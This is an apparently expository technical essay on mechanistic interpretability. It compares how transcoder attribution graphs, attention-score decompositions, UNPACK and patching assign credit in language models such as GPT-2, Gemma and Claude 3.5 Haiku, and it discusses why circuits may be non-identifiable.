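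A transcoder can replace a computation in steps with a shallow lookup table, even though the table normally needs many more features, because the penalty applies only to active features. It can hold a separate feature for each of many cases without increasing the penalty, as long as few of them are active at once. Per-layer transcoders have less room for this shortcut because, as Olah points out, a transcoder that has to reproduce the model's state after every step can't differ very much from the model's own method.

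The toy network is an easy case for a lookup table because it has only 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may often be impractical for real text, which is enormously varied. They propose either adding up the norms of the decoder vectors separately, so that writing to *N* layers is penalized as much as using *N* features, or letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an informal trial on Qwen3 models, separate norms made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers, so the joint norm may be only part of the explanation.

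### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible case. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The graph built with per-layer transcoders has a seven-step path through Copenhagen features. These activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. In the cross-layer graph, all the Copenhagen features move down to layer 1 and the mutual strengthening disappears. They write that if this strengthening happens in the model itself, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to the model.

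The shorter graph is easier to read and avoids the risk that a missing feature somewhere in a long chain cuts off everything before it. But a feature the model merely repeats can look the same in the graph as a computation the transcoder skips. To tell them apart, Lange and colleagues suggest breaking the connection between the layers. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only adds more of the same feature, but fail if that layer transforms what the earlier one computed.

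Lange and colleagues also looked for traces of skipping in language models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. On several dozen prompts for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed a similar amount.

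The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it may seem. A cross-layer feature counts towards the layer where it reads, even if it writes to the output many layers later, so this way of counting produces some shift towards early layers by itself. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, and differences in training could explain part of the gap.

The pattern also varies between models. Zhuo and colleagues gave their transcoder for Qwen3-8B a fixed total of 360 active features per token and let training distribute them over 36 layers. The largest number, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the part of the model hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 received 13.8 although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer only 0.9. They explain the surplus in the early layers as Lange and colleagues do: features there can write to all later layers with little downside. Features from earlier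 layers also help reconstruct the last layers.

The replacement and completeness scores wouldn't reveal a skipped step, because only error nodes lower them. In the XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder makes no errors, so its graph would get the highest possible value on both.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The sharpest conflict in the study concerns the MIT licence, a short legal text included with much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. Lange and colleagues asked whether this prediction relies only on memorised text or also on the model's general knowledge of English.

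In the per-layer graph, two groups of features in the late layers lead to the answer. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that form. The verb features get their input directly from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. The "sell" features depend on a larger network that detects "and/or" and, separately, the topic of software licences. There are also a few direct connections from words typical of the licence. Lange and colleagues interpret this graph as ordinary grammar with a small correction from memory.

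The cross-layer graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. No feature corresponds to the general verb group. Anyone with only this graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word of a memorised text.

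Several experiments suggest that the verb features represent something real. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When Lange and colleagues steered the model against these features, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on an invented licence also moved the predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing". If the features had been active only in the MIT licence, a cross-layer transcoder could reasonably have merged them into a feature for that text. Since they also affect predictions in other text, a graph without them omits a step that the model seems to use.

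Lange and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the transcoder likely to omit features in general, but they were still working on further cases, and it may simply have missed one group of features on one prompt. The steering results show that these directions can change the verb form, but not that the model depends on them when it predicts "sell" in the real licence. Lange and colleagues say they can't tell which graph is right, because nobody knows how Gemma actually produces the word. The model may use a lookup table here, in which case the cross-layer graph would be correct and the intermediate steps would be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders.

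### Errors in ordinary transcoders

The XOR network might suggest trusting the per-layer graph whenever the two disagree. But Olah gives an example in which an ordinary one-layer transcoder goes wrong. The model in this case computes the absolute value of each input number, which takes two ReLU neurons per number:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

When trained on random inputs, the transcoder recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data the same input, with 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere. The transcoder now developed a feature that recognises this input and produces the whole answer for it, and the features for the three separate numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on it. The transcoder had memorised this input, although the model does not treat it differently from any other.

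This happens when an input is repeated often and the training favours few active features, since using one feature for the whole input incurs a smaller penalty than using three. Olah presents the work as preliminary, and the example is even simpler than the XOR network. Still, it is directly relevant to the licence, because the MIT licence is repeated in a great many places and both kinds of transcoder are trained to use few features. The cross-layer feature for the commas in this particular list could therefore reflect the transcoder's memory of the text. The direct connections from licence words in the per-layer graph could too, in which case even the small correction from memory would not come from Gemma.

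As a possible remedy, Olah also trained the transcoder to match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, as well as the output itself. On the repeated input, the true model responds to each number separately, while the memorising feature makes every part of the output depend on all three. Training it this way removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly off. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real language model, where neurons that represent several concepts at once blur these responses.

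## The view that the graphs answer different questions

Two graphs can disagree without either being wrong, because "which token mattered?" can mean which tokens the attention heads attended to, what each part of the model added to the final state, what raised or lowered the logit of this output, or what would change if someone removed a part. On this view, most disputes end once people state which question each graph is meant to answer.

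The view makes a claim that we can check. If two methods measure different things, some change to the model or the target should alter one set of scores and leave the other alone. Such changes are easy to name:

| Question | Method | A change that leaves the scores as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the heads attend? | Attention rollout | Different value vectors with the same attention weights |
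| What did each part add to the state? | Contribution routes | A different output token |
| What pushed this output? | Attribution graph, ALTI-Logit | Different queries and keys that give the same attention weights |
| What would change without this part? | Ablation, patching | A different mechanism that responds to the edit in the same way |

In the worked example with tokens A, B and C, each graph was correct for its own row of this table. The graphs conflicted only if a reader took the top token in each to be "the most important".

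### Where a head attends and what it copies

An experiment by Chen and colleagues separates two of these questions and holds everything else constant. Their method, UNPACK, passes credit for a logit backwards through the model, and at every head it has to divide the head's credit among the tokens that the head attended to. They compared two ways of doing this beyond the first step back from the logit. One uses the attention weights as the shares, and the other uses how much each token supplied of what the attention block wrote. They ran both on GPT-2 small, with 50 prompts of each type, and recorded the credit of the marker at the start of the text, which is an attention sink:

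| Prompts | Marker's share of positive credit, by attention weight | The same, by content supplied | Marker ranks first, by attention weight | The same, by content supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 28.9% | 18.8% | 32% | 0% |
| Factual recall | 22.3% | 13.0% | 18% | 0% |
| General text | 9.2% | 6.5% | 4% | 0% |

On an indirect-object prompt, the heads attend to the marker but copy little from it, so the two rankings can differ without either program having a bug.

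Attribution graphs, by contrast, show where the model copied information from but not why it attended there. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph shows that the model copied the answer from the earlier "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku in two steps.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

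The first step explains the score that a head gives to a position before the softmax. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the state at the query position if the state at the key position stays fixed, and the other way round. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two states and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, the score is

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k .$$

A sparse autoencoder can write each state as a sum of active features plus a bias and an error. If the features at the query position have directions $f_i$ and activations $a_i$, and those at the key position have directions $g_j$ and activations $b_j$, then

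$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j \;+\; \text{terms that contain a bias or an error}.$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. Sorting them by size shows which pairs made the head attend. With 100 active features at each position, there would be 10,000 pairs to sort for a single head.

The terms explain a position's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. With only two positions, a score of 2 gives a weight above 0.99 if the other score is −5, and below 0.001 if the other score is 10. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the terms for the other positions, including negative terms that keep attention away, but they still have to find the important ones by hand. They also leave out the effect of word order on attention. If a text mentioned several aunts, the model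 would presumably have to prefer the most recent one, and their account of the "Aunt Sally" prompt doesn't cover that.

### The share of an edge that each head carries

Using these explanations requires knowing which heads matter for a given edge, and an ordinary attribution graph doesn't record this. An edge between two features can cross several layers, and at each layer it can stay in the residual stream or pass through any head. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow $13^5$, or 371,293, combinations, before counting the positions in between.

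Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the nodes. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. The part of an edge that goes through attention is then

$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \alpha_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where *s* is the source feature, *t* is the target feature, $a$ and $v$ are their activations and directions, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices that head *h* uses for copying, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. Each term is one head's share, which they call its head loading.

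In the extended graph of Kamath and colleagues, edges between neighbouring layers also pass through the MLP, which is not linear, so these edges may hold only close to the prompt at hand. Transcoders avoid this problem. Kamath and colleagues accepted it because the alternatives they tried, which kept transcoders and added learned features for the attention layers, built up so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graph. The extended graph therefore differs from the old one in more than its added edges.

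### What the attention scores explain

For "Aunt Sally", the method found two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the previous word because a "first name" feature on the query side matches a "title before a name" feature on the key side. These heads copy the information that the name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their queries match keys for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular.

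To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with the highest loadings, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" from their keys only, which left what the heads could copy unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they could get this result by editing fewer than half as many heads, presumably because other heads otherwise compensate. The first "Aunt" therefore affects the answer by marking "Sally" as the place to attend, which is compatible with a graph of copied content that gives most credit to "Sally".

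An attention head can match several pairs of features at once. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the word "Mary" at the end matches a feature for "the token after Mary", and separately the aunt-or-uncle features match each other. The crossed pairs, which take the query feature from one match and the key feature from the other, contribute little to the attention score. If a single match explained the score, each pair's term would be the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature, so two strong pairs would imply strong crossed pairs. The head therefore combines at least two independent matches when it attends to "Sue".

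The split also supplies most of the missing explanation for the question about the end of World War II. The heads that lead to "(B)" attend to features for correct answers. A constant part of the query makes them do this to some extent in any context, and they do it more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to option A or C, again only on the key side, and report that the results support this mechanism. It is still unclear how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combine, but error nodes hide the connections between the tokens.

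The best case for separating the two questions is a prompt about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Haiku outputs "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the feature that leads to the answer, and no difference between the source features explains the opposite results. The heads that carry the edge do differ. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and writes a signal that the statement is plausible. Another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit and writes a signal that something is wrong. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 is 23. Where these heads attend determines the answer, so a graph with frozen attention can omit how the answer was determined even if all its edges are correct.

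These results come from a handful of prompts on one model, and the researchers chose the heads and features for each intervention after looking at the graph. They also warn that a head's label describes its role in one prompt and may not fit others.

### A substitute with interpretable attention

Explaining attention head by head assumes that a head is a sensible unit. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, doubt this for the same reason that others doubt that single neurons are. Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also complete acronyms, and earlier researchers tried to interpret the heads in GPT-2 but failed for more than 90% of them. If a head does several jobs, its queries and keys mix the reasons for all of them, and no single head shows the full reason for a job that several heads share.

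Their remedy is the attention counterpart of a transcoder, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It takes the input of an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output with thousands of small heads, each of which can write in only one direction. For the language model Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original ones in each layer, and only the 64 most active write at any token. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 replace 32, with 128 active. The activation of a small head at position *i* is a plain sum over earlier tokens,

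$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is its attention weight and $v_j$ is now a single number. One can therefore read off which tokens it attended to and how much each supplied.

For the prompt "36+62=", three small heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. In Pythia, a small head that repeats the word "you" corresponds to two original heads in almost equal parts, and about a quarter of the small heads are spread over several original heads. An attention graph of the original heads would split such a small head across several nodes, while a graph of small heads would show it as one node, and both graphs could be correct.

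OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind this work, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders into what it calls a complete replacement model, in which learned components replace both the MLPs and the attention layers. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each attention node in the resulting graphs comes with the features, and the pairs of query and key features, that contributed most to its attention. A single graph can then show both what information attention moved and why it attended to the position that information came from. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a version of the Dallas–Austin graph with these nodes.

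However, the explanation applies to Lorsa, which substitutes for the original attention heads. He and colleagues found that Lorsa's queries and keys don't just copy those of the original heads. This may be an advantage if the original heads are the wrong units, but it also means Lorsa could attend for different reasons than the model does. The doubts that the MIT licence case raised about transcoders therefore also apply to Lorsa.

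### Contributing to a prediction and causing it

Contribution routes and patching can both produce a list of heads for a task, and the lists differ. Ferrando and Voita count a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its edges survives a threshold of 0.03. For indirect object identification, the routes include generic heads. Subtracting the routes for the three-name control sentences removes these heads, but it also largely removes the previous-token heads, which belong to the published circuit, because they are about as active in the control sentences as in the original ones.

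The second task is harder to settle. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They used path patching and found that the last four MLPs compute the comparison and depend on heads that carry the starting year. In their contrast prompts, the starting year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads in their routes, along with many others. But when they computed the routes for the 01 prompts, all the important heads stayed important, so subtraction removed the heads that patching had identified. When they used 00 instead of 01, the greater-than heads did become less important.

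Ferrando and Voita attribute this to the task, because after 01 the model still has to exclude 00 and so still has to compare numbers. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template chosen by a person. However, they changed the contrast for the routes and did not repeat the patching with 00.

The two methods can also disagree for a simpler reason, which is that subtracting two importance scores is different from replacing one vector with another. Suppose a head adds (2, 0) to the final state when the year ends in 32 and (0, 2) when it ends in 01, and that its importance is 10% both times. The difference in importance is zero, so the head disappears from the subtracted routes. But patching replaces (2, 0) with (0, 2), which can change the answer completely. The same reasoning would explain why the previous-token heads disappear on the other task, since a head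 can be equally important on two prompts and still carry the information that distinguishes them.

The dependence on a contrast is also less of a defect than Ferrando and Voita suggest. A head's effect is always relative to a comparison, and 01 and 00 are different comparisons. The dependence becomes a defect when a paper reports a circuit without its contrast, because a reader may then take the circuit for the list of heads necessary for the prediction.

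Patched circuits also usually differ from flow graphs in scope. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure averages scores over a whole dataset and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model handles all the examples in the same way. If half the prompts relied on one head and the other half on another, the circuit would contain both, though no prompt used both. Even similar prompts can use different components. Hanna and colleagues found that a variant of the year prompt used their entire circuit plus another MLP and two more heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that circuits for single indirect-object prompts fall into recurring families, and infers that some of the apparent instability of circuits comes from systematic differences between templates. A flow graph for one prompt can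 therefore disagree with a published circuit and still be right about that prompt.

### UNPACK

If the methods differ only in their questions, one description of the model should be able to answer several of them. Chen and colleagues built UNPACK for this purpose. They object that a method that scores tokens and a method that scores heads have no quantity in common, so nobody can compare them. UNPACK treats attention blocks and MLPs as the same kind of object, a weighted sum of values. In a head, the values come from earlier tokens and the attention weights select among them. In an MLP, each neuron has a fixed value, and its activation determines how much of that value the MLP adds. From a single run, UNPACK then works backwards:

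1. It gives each component credit for what it adds directly to the target's logit.
2. It divides a head's credit among the source tokens, and an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to how much each one supplied.
3. It passes a neuron's credit to the earlier components that activated it. For a source token in a head, one third of the credit goes to the components behind the key, one third to those behind the query and one third to those behind the value.
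4. It repeats this for every component that received credit, until all of it reaches the input tokens.

The result gives the strength of the connection between two components, the paths that carried the most credit, and a signed score for each input token.

Chen and colleagues checked the connections in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They removed one component's output from the input of all later attention blocks, or of all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation with the connection scores was between 0.72 and 0.96. For the paths, they used the circuit for indirect object identification. They started UNPACK at the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads by credit, over 100 prompts:

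| Connection in the published circuit | Through | Median rank, without layer 0 | Median rank, with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | query | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 1 | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | value | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | key | 3 | 7 |

Graphs with frozen attention lack the first and last of these connections, which run through queries and keys. UNPACK also correctly connects the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, since these heads rank only tenth when one follows the keys instead. A method that needs no intervention can therefore recover a good part of what patching found.

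The last column shows where contribution and cause differ. The heads in layer 0, the first layer, receive a lot of credit on every prompt. One of them supplies 13.1% of the credit for the name movers on the original sentences and 16.7% on the three-name sentences, where no name repeats. The strongest S-inhibition head supplies only 1.5% on the original sentences and 0.6% on the three-name sentences. One duplicate-token head's share of the credit for the S-inhibition heads falls from 4.4% to 0.2%. Ranking by credit alone would put the generic layer 0 heads on top, while comparing credit between the two kinds of sentence picks out the heads that patching found.

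Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 heads act like a bias, a constant that the model adds whatever the prompt. They can still be necessary, as the start marker was in the robot-control model. Asking what would change without a part is different from asking what distinguishes one prompt from another, although patching studies often treat these as the same question.

The greater-than task has no equally good control sentence, as the dispute over 01 and 00 shows, so Chen and colleagues could not run the same comparison there. Excluding layer 0, the component groups that Hanna and colleagues named rank in the top four. Agreement is uneven within a group, since of six heads that path patching connects to one late MLP, the best ranks 2nd out of 60 and the worst 31st.

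### Copying and suppression

The token scores allow a finer test. On the Mary-and-John prompt, the second "John" has two opposite roles: the model could copy it to the output, and its repetition tells the model to avoid that name. Chen and colleagues measured how much credit it gets for predicting "John" over "Mary", and compared this with the third name in the control sentences. The third name's credit for predicting itself shows copying without suppression. Its credit for predicting another name shows what a word in that position gets anyway. The percentages are shares of the positive credit on the prompt:

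| Method | Third name, for itself | Third name, for another name | First "John", for "John" | Second "John", for "John" | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 11.2 | 4.8 | undefined |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 43.7 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 0.67 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 22.2 | 7.3 | 1.09 |

The last column is the drop from the first number to the fourth, divided by the drop from the first to the second. It is 0 if copying was unaffected and 1 if suppression removed it completely. In UNPACK, the second "John" receives even less credit than an unrelated name in that position would. The five Pythia models show the same pattern. The first "John" always receives more credit than the second, and the second's credit is negative in three of the models.

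Information Flow Routes gives the same scores for any target, so the measure is undefined for it. Chen and colleagues still count the low figure of 4.8 as a sign of suppression, but the second "John" would also get 4.8 with "Mary" as the target, so the figure can't show which name the word suppresses.

The other methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. CP-LRP is a version of AttnLRP that treats attention as frozen. The second "John" acts mostly by redirecting attention, so CP-LRP finds less suppression, as expected. The results also depend on how the target is defined. GPT-2's logits are around −100, and adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. AttnLRP's credits add up to the number they explain, so when Chen and colleagues applied it to the raw logit, the total was negative on 99.5% of examples and the attributions were inverted. They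 used the logit relative to the vocabulary's average instead.

### Conflicts that survive the same question

Some disagreements in the table can't be explained as easily by saying that the methods answer different questions. AttnLRP and UNPACK both follow queries and keys as well as values, explain the same difference between two logits, and give signed scores to the same tokens. Yet they give opposite signs to the third name's contribution to predicting another name.

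If every difference between two formulas counted as a difference of question, no two graphs could ever conflict, and the view would be empty. So it isn't enough to reply that the two methods mean different things by "contribute". A question has to make sense without naming the method that answers it. "How much would the logit fall if we deleted this value vector and kept all attention weights?" meets this requirement and has one right answer. "How much did this token contribute through queries, keys and values together?" doesn't, because nothing in the model justifies giving each of the three a third of the credit.

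Chen and colleagues argue that UNPACK's numbers have a definite meaning because they follow from two assumptions about the architecture, although they acknowledge some further choices. One concerns contributions that cancel. Suppose two components add +5 and −4 to a score, for a total of 1. Dividing one unit of credit in proportion gives them +5 and −4 units, and repeating this over many layers makes the numbers extremely large. UNPACK therefore never divides by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute values, here 80% of 9, or 7.2. They then get +0.69 and −0.56, and most of the original unit disappears. The architecture doesn't dictate this safeguard, but it is necessary because token rankings are close to chance without it, and results were stable over a wide range of settings.

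The same problem occurs within each of the other questions. Given the same attention weights, rollout and the strongest-path score can rank words differently. Vector length and the proximity rule can also rank the same vectors differently. The two graphs for the MIT licence both trace features to the word "sell", but through different steps.

Most questions in the first table have exact answers for a single step. For example, one head's attention weight, the vector that head adds and the vector's direct effect on a logit can all be computed exactly. Across many layers, a method also needs a rule for combining the steps and for dividing credit where they interact or cancel. Two graphs can be built to answer the same question with different rules, and stating the question more carefully won't make them agree.

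## The view that there is no single true path

Two methods can explain the same logit in the same units and still divide the credit differently, because nothing in the model dictates how to divide it. Some researchers conclude that it is a mistake to look for one true path. That conclusion can mean several things, which differ greatly in strength:

1. Redundancy: the model uses several routes to the output at once.
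2. Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations pass the same tests, so the evidence cannot pick one of them.
3. Indeterminacy: no fact about the model makes one explanation right and the others wrong.

A model with redundant routes to a prediction could still have a single correct graph, which would show all the routes. A single graph could also be correct even if we can't tell which one it is. Lange and colleagues could not tell whether the per-layer or the cross-layer graph of the MIT licence was right, but Gemma may still work in only one of the two ways.

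### Two routes that each suffice

Suppose that two attention heads supply the amounts *a* and *b*, and that the output is

$$\min(1,\; a+b), \qquad \text{with } a = b = 1 .$$

The heads supply 2 in total, but the output is capped at 1. If we remove either head, the other still supplies 1 and the output stays the same. If we remove both, it falls to 0. The gradient is zero for each head, because a slightly larger or smaller *a* still leaves the sum above 1. Removing one head at a time and taking the gradient therefore both give each head zero credit, while a rule that divides credit in proportion to what each head supplied gives each of them half.

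Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls such cases overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several simultaneous causes, each sufficient on its own. Experiments that remove one component at a time systematically miss these causes. Removing components in groups would find them, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

A program that searches for a small circuit has the same problem. If it tests *a* first, it finds that removing *a* doesn't change the output, so it deletes *a*. It must then keep *b*, and the circuit is *b* alone. If it tests *b* first, the circuit is *a* alone. Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, but they share no components.

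Yet we know everything about this model. Each head supplies 1, and the cap discards the excess. A graph with both heads and the cap would be complete. We can't say which head produced the output, but only because it is a mistake to assume that just one of them did.

The formula does not specify how a network computes the cap. It could use $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ or $a + b - \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which are equal for all values of *a* and *b*. With $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, the neuron is inactive in our example and the output comes from the constant 1, so an attribution graph would have no path from either head. With $a + b - \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, each head adds 1 directly to the output and the neuron subtracts 1. The two networks would have the same output even if heads were removed, but looking at the neuron would show which formula a network uses. The computation is therefore determinate,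 even though it cannot be identified from the output alone.

### Regrouping a sum

The same vector can also be written as different sums. A residual stream state of (2, 2) is the sum of 2 · (1, 0) and 2 · (0, 1), but it is also 2 · (1, 1). An attribution graph could therefore use either two features or one and reproduce the state exactly. A transcoder trained to use few active features would tend to use the single feature. Contribution routes can similarly treat attention heads as separate vectors or combine them into one attention block.

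Some of these groupings explain the model better than others. If the two coordinates vary independently on other prompts, and different neurons read each one, the description with two features will predict the model's behaviour better. But the numbers from this prompt alone don't show which grouping is better.

### Paths whose steps don't add up

A path can also fail as a whole even when every step in it is correct. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it. Likewise, an early feature in a network could both disturb the answer and trigger the correction, so that removing the feature would leave the answer unchanged.

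The steps combine reliably if all the information passes through the intermediate node. The complete residual stream after a layer meets this condition, but Mueller points out that it is too coarse to interpret easily. The nodes in all three kinds of flow graph are smaller, since each covers at most one token position.

Researchers therefore have to decide whether a node belongs in the graph if it affects the next node but not the output. A circuit found earlier in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item" with no incoming edges. Mueller ran the same method again with that feature, rather than the output, as the target. The new graph had paths from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The two graphs contain different nodes because the rules for including them were different,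 and both graphs can be right.

### Self-repair

In self-repair, also called the hydra effect, later components compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. Those later components may do nothing in the unaltered run, even though their compensation can look like redundancy.

Suppose instead that the output in the example is $a + b$, where the first head supplies $a = 1$ and the second supplies $b = \text{ReLU}(1-a)$. In the normal run, $b$ is 0, so the first head supplies the entire output. When we remove the first head, $b$ rises to 1 and the output stays the same. The removal experiment gives the same result as it did for the two parallel routes, but here a graph that shows only the first head is correct.

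We can distinguish the cases by removing the first head while holding the second at its value from the normal run. If the second head is a backup, *b* stays at 0 and the output falls to 0. If the two heads are parallel routes, *b* stays at 1 and so does the output.

The backup heads that take over from GPT-2 small's name movers are an example of self-repair, and Kamath and colleagues found signs of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku too. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they had to steer more than twice as many heads when the other heads' attention was free to change as when it was frozen. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to, but they left a closer study for future work. The effect of freezing fits this explanation, because freezing would make no difference if the other heads' attention had stayed the same anyway. Redundancy may also have played a part, since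 several of the steered heads may have carried the name in parallel from the start.

Self-repair can thus explain why a flow graph and an ablation disagree about a head, even when it is clear what happened in the original run.

### Small networks with all their explanations

The best evidence for non-identifiability comes from networks so small that researchers can list every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, took the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so explanations at different levels of detail don't count as incompatible.

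They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. Then they searched for explanations in two directions.

They started with circuits, running every subgraph as its own network, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

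Starting from algorithms, they chose two formulas for XOR, which can be written in many ways, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". They then searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. In a perfect match, swapping a group's state between two inputs always changed the output exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

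As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

The huge totals probably exaggerate the problem. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra edge can count as another perfect circuit, and XOR has only four input combinations, so an interpretation needs to fit only four cases. The matches between formulas and neurons are harder to dismiss, because the matches for both formulas passed an intervention test.

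It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last part of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but this part again had layers of only three neurons. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more things at once, which might reduce the number of explanations further, but its larger size tends to increase it.

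### Circuits with few edges in common

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can test whether a circuit is unique by searching for a second one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Each circuit had to work by itself, with all other edges set to zero. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that occur in either. On other standard tasks, two such circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

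Some of the variety comes from the search programs. ACDC, a widely used one, tests edges one at a time and deletes those that seem not to matter. When Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, it returned different circuits, as we would expect from the example with *a* and *b*. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them.

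Chen, Jin and colleagues ran their own search method 20 times, and only 11 edges occurred in every circuit. A circuit of just those 11 edges still predicted the right name over 90% of the time, which looks like a common core. From the 11, they extracted a circuit of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. They deny that these three edges are a core, because they found good circuits without any of them when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

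Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue that their circuits are not backups, because all of them are already active in the normal model. Their test doesn't establish this, because setting everything else to zero shows what a subgraph can do alone, and the subgraph may behave differently when the rest of the model is running.

The circuit with three edges is a good example. It leads from the input through the first MLP to the value vectors of one head in layer 10, and from there to the output. No edge reaches the head's queries or keys, so the head attends to all positions equally. In the full model, this is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's logit. The circuit may succeed because the head now lowers each name's logit once per occurrence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher logit. That would solve the task by counting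 names, whereas the full model's heads attend selectively.

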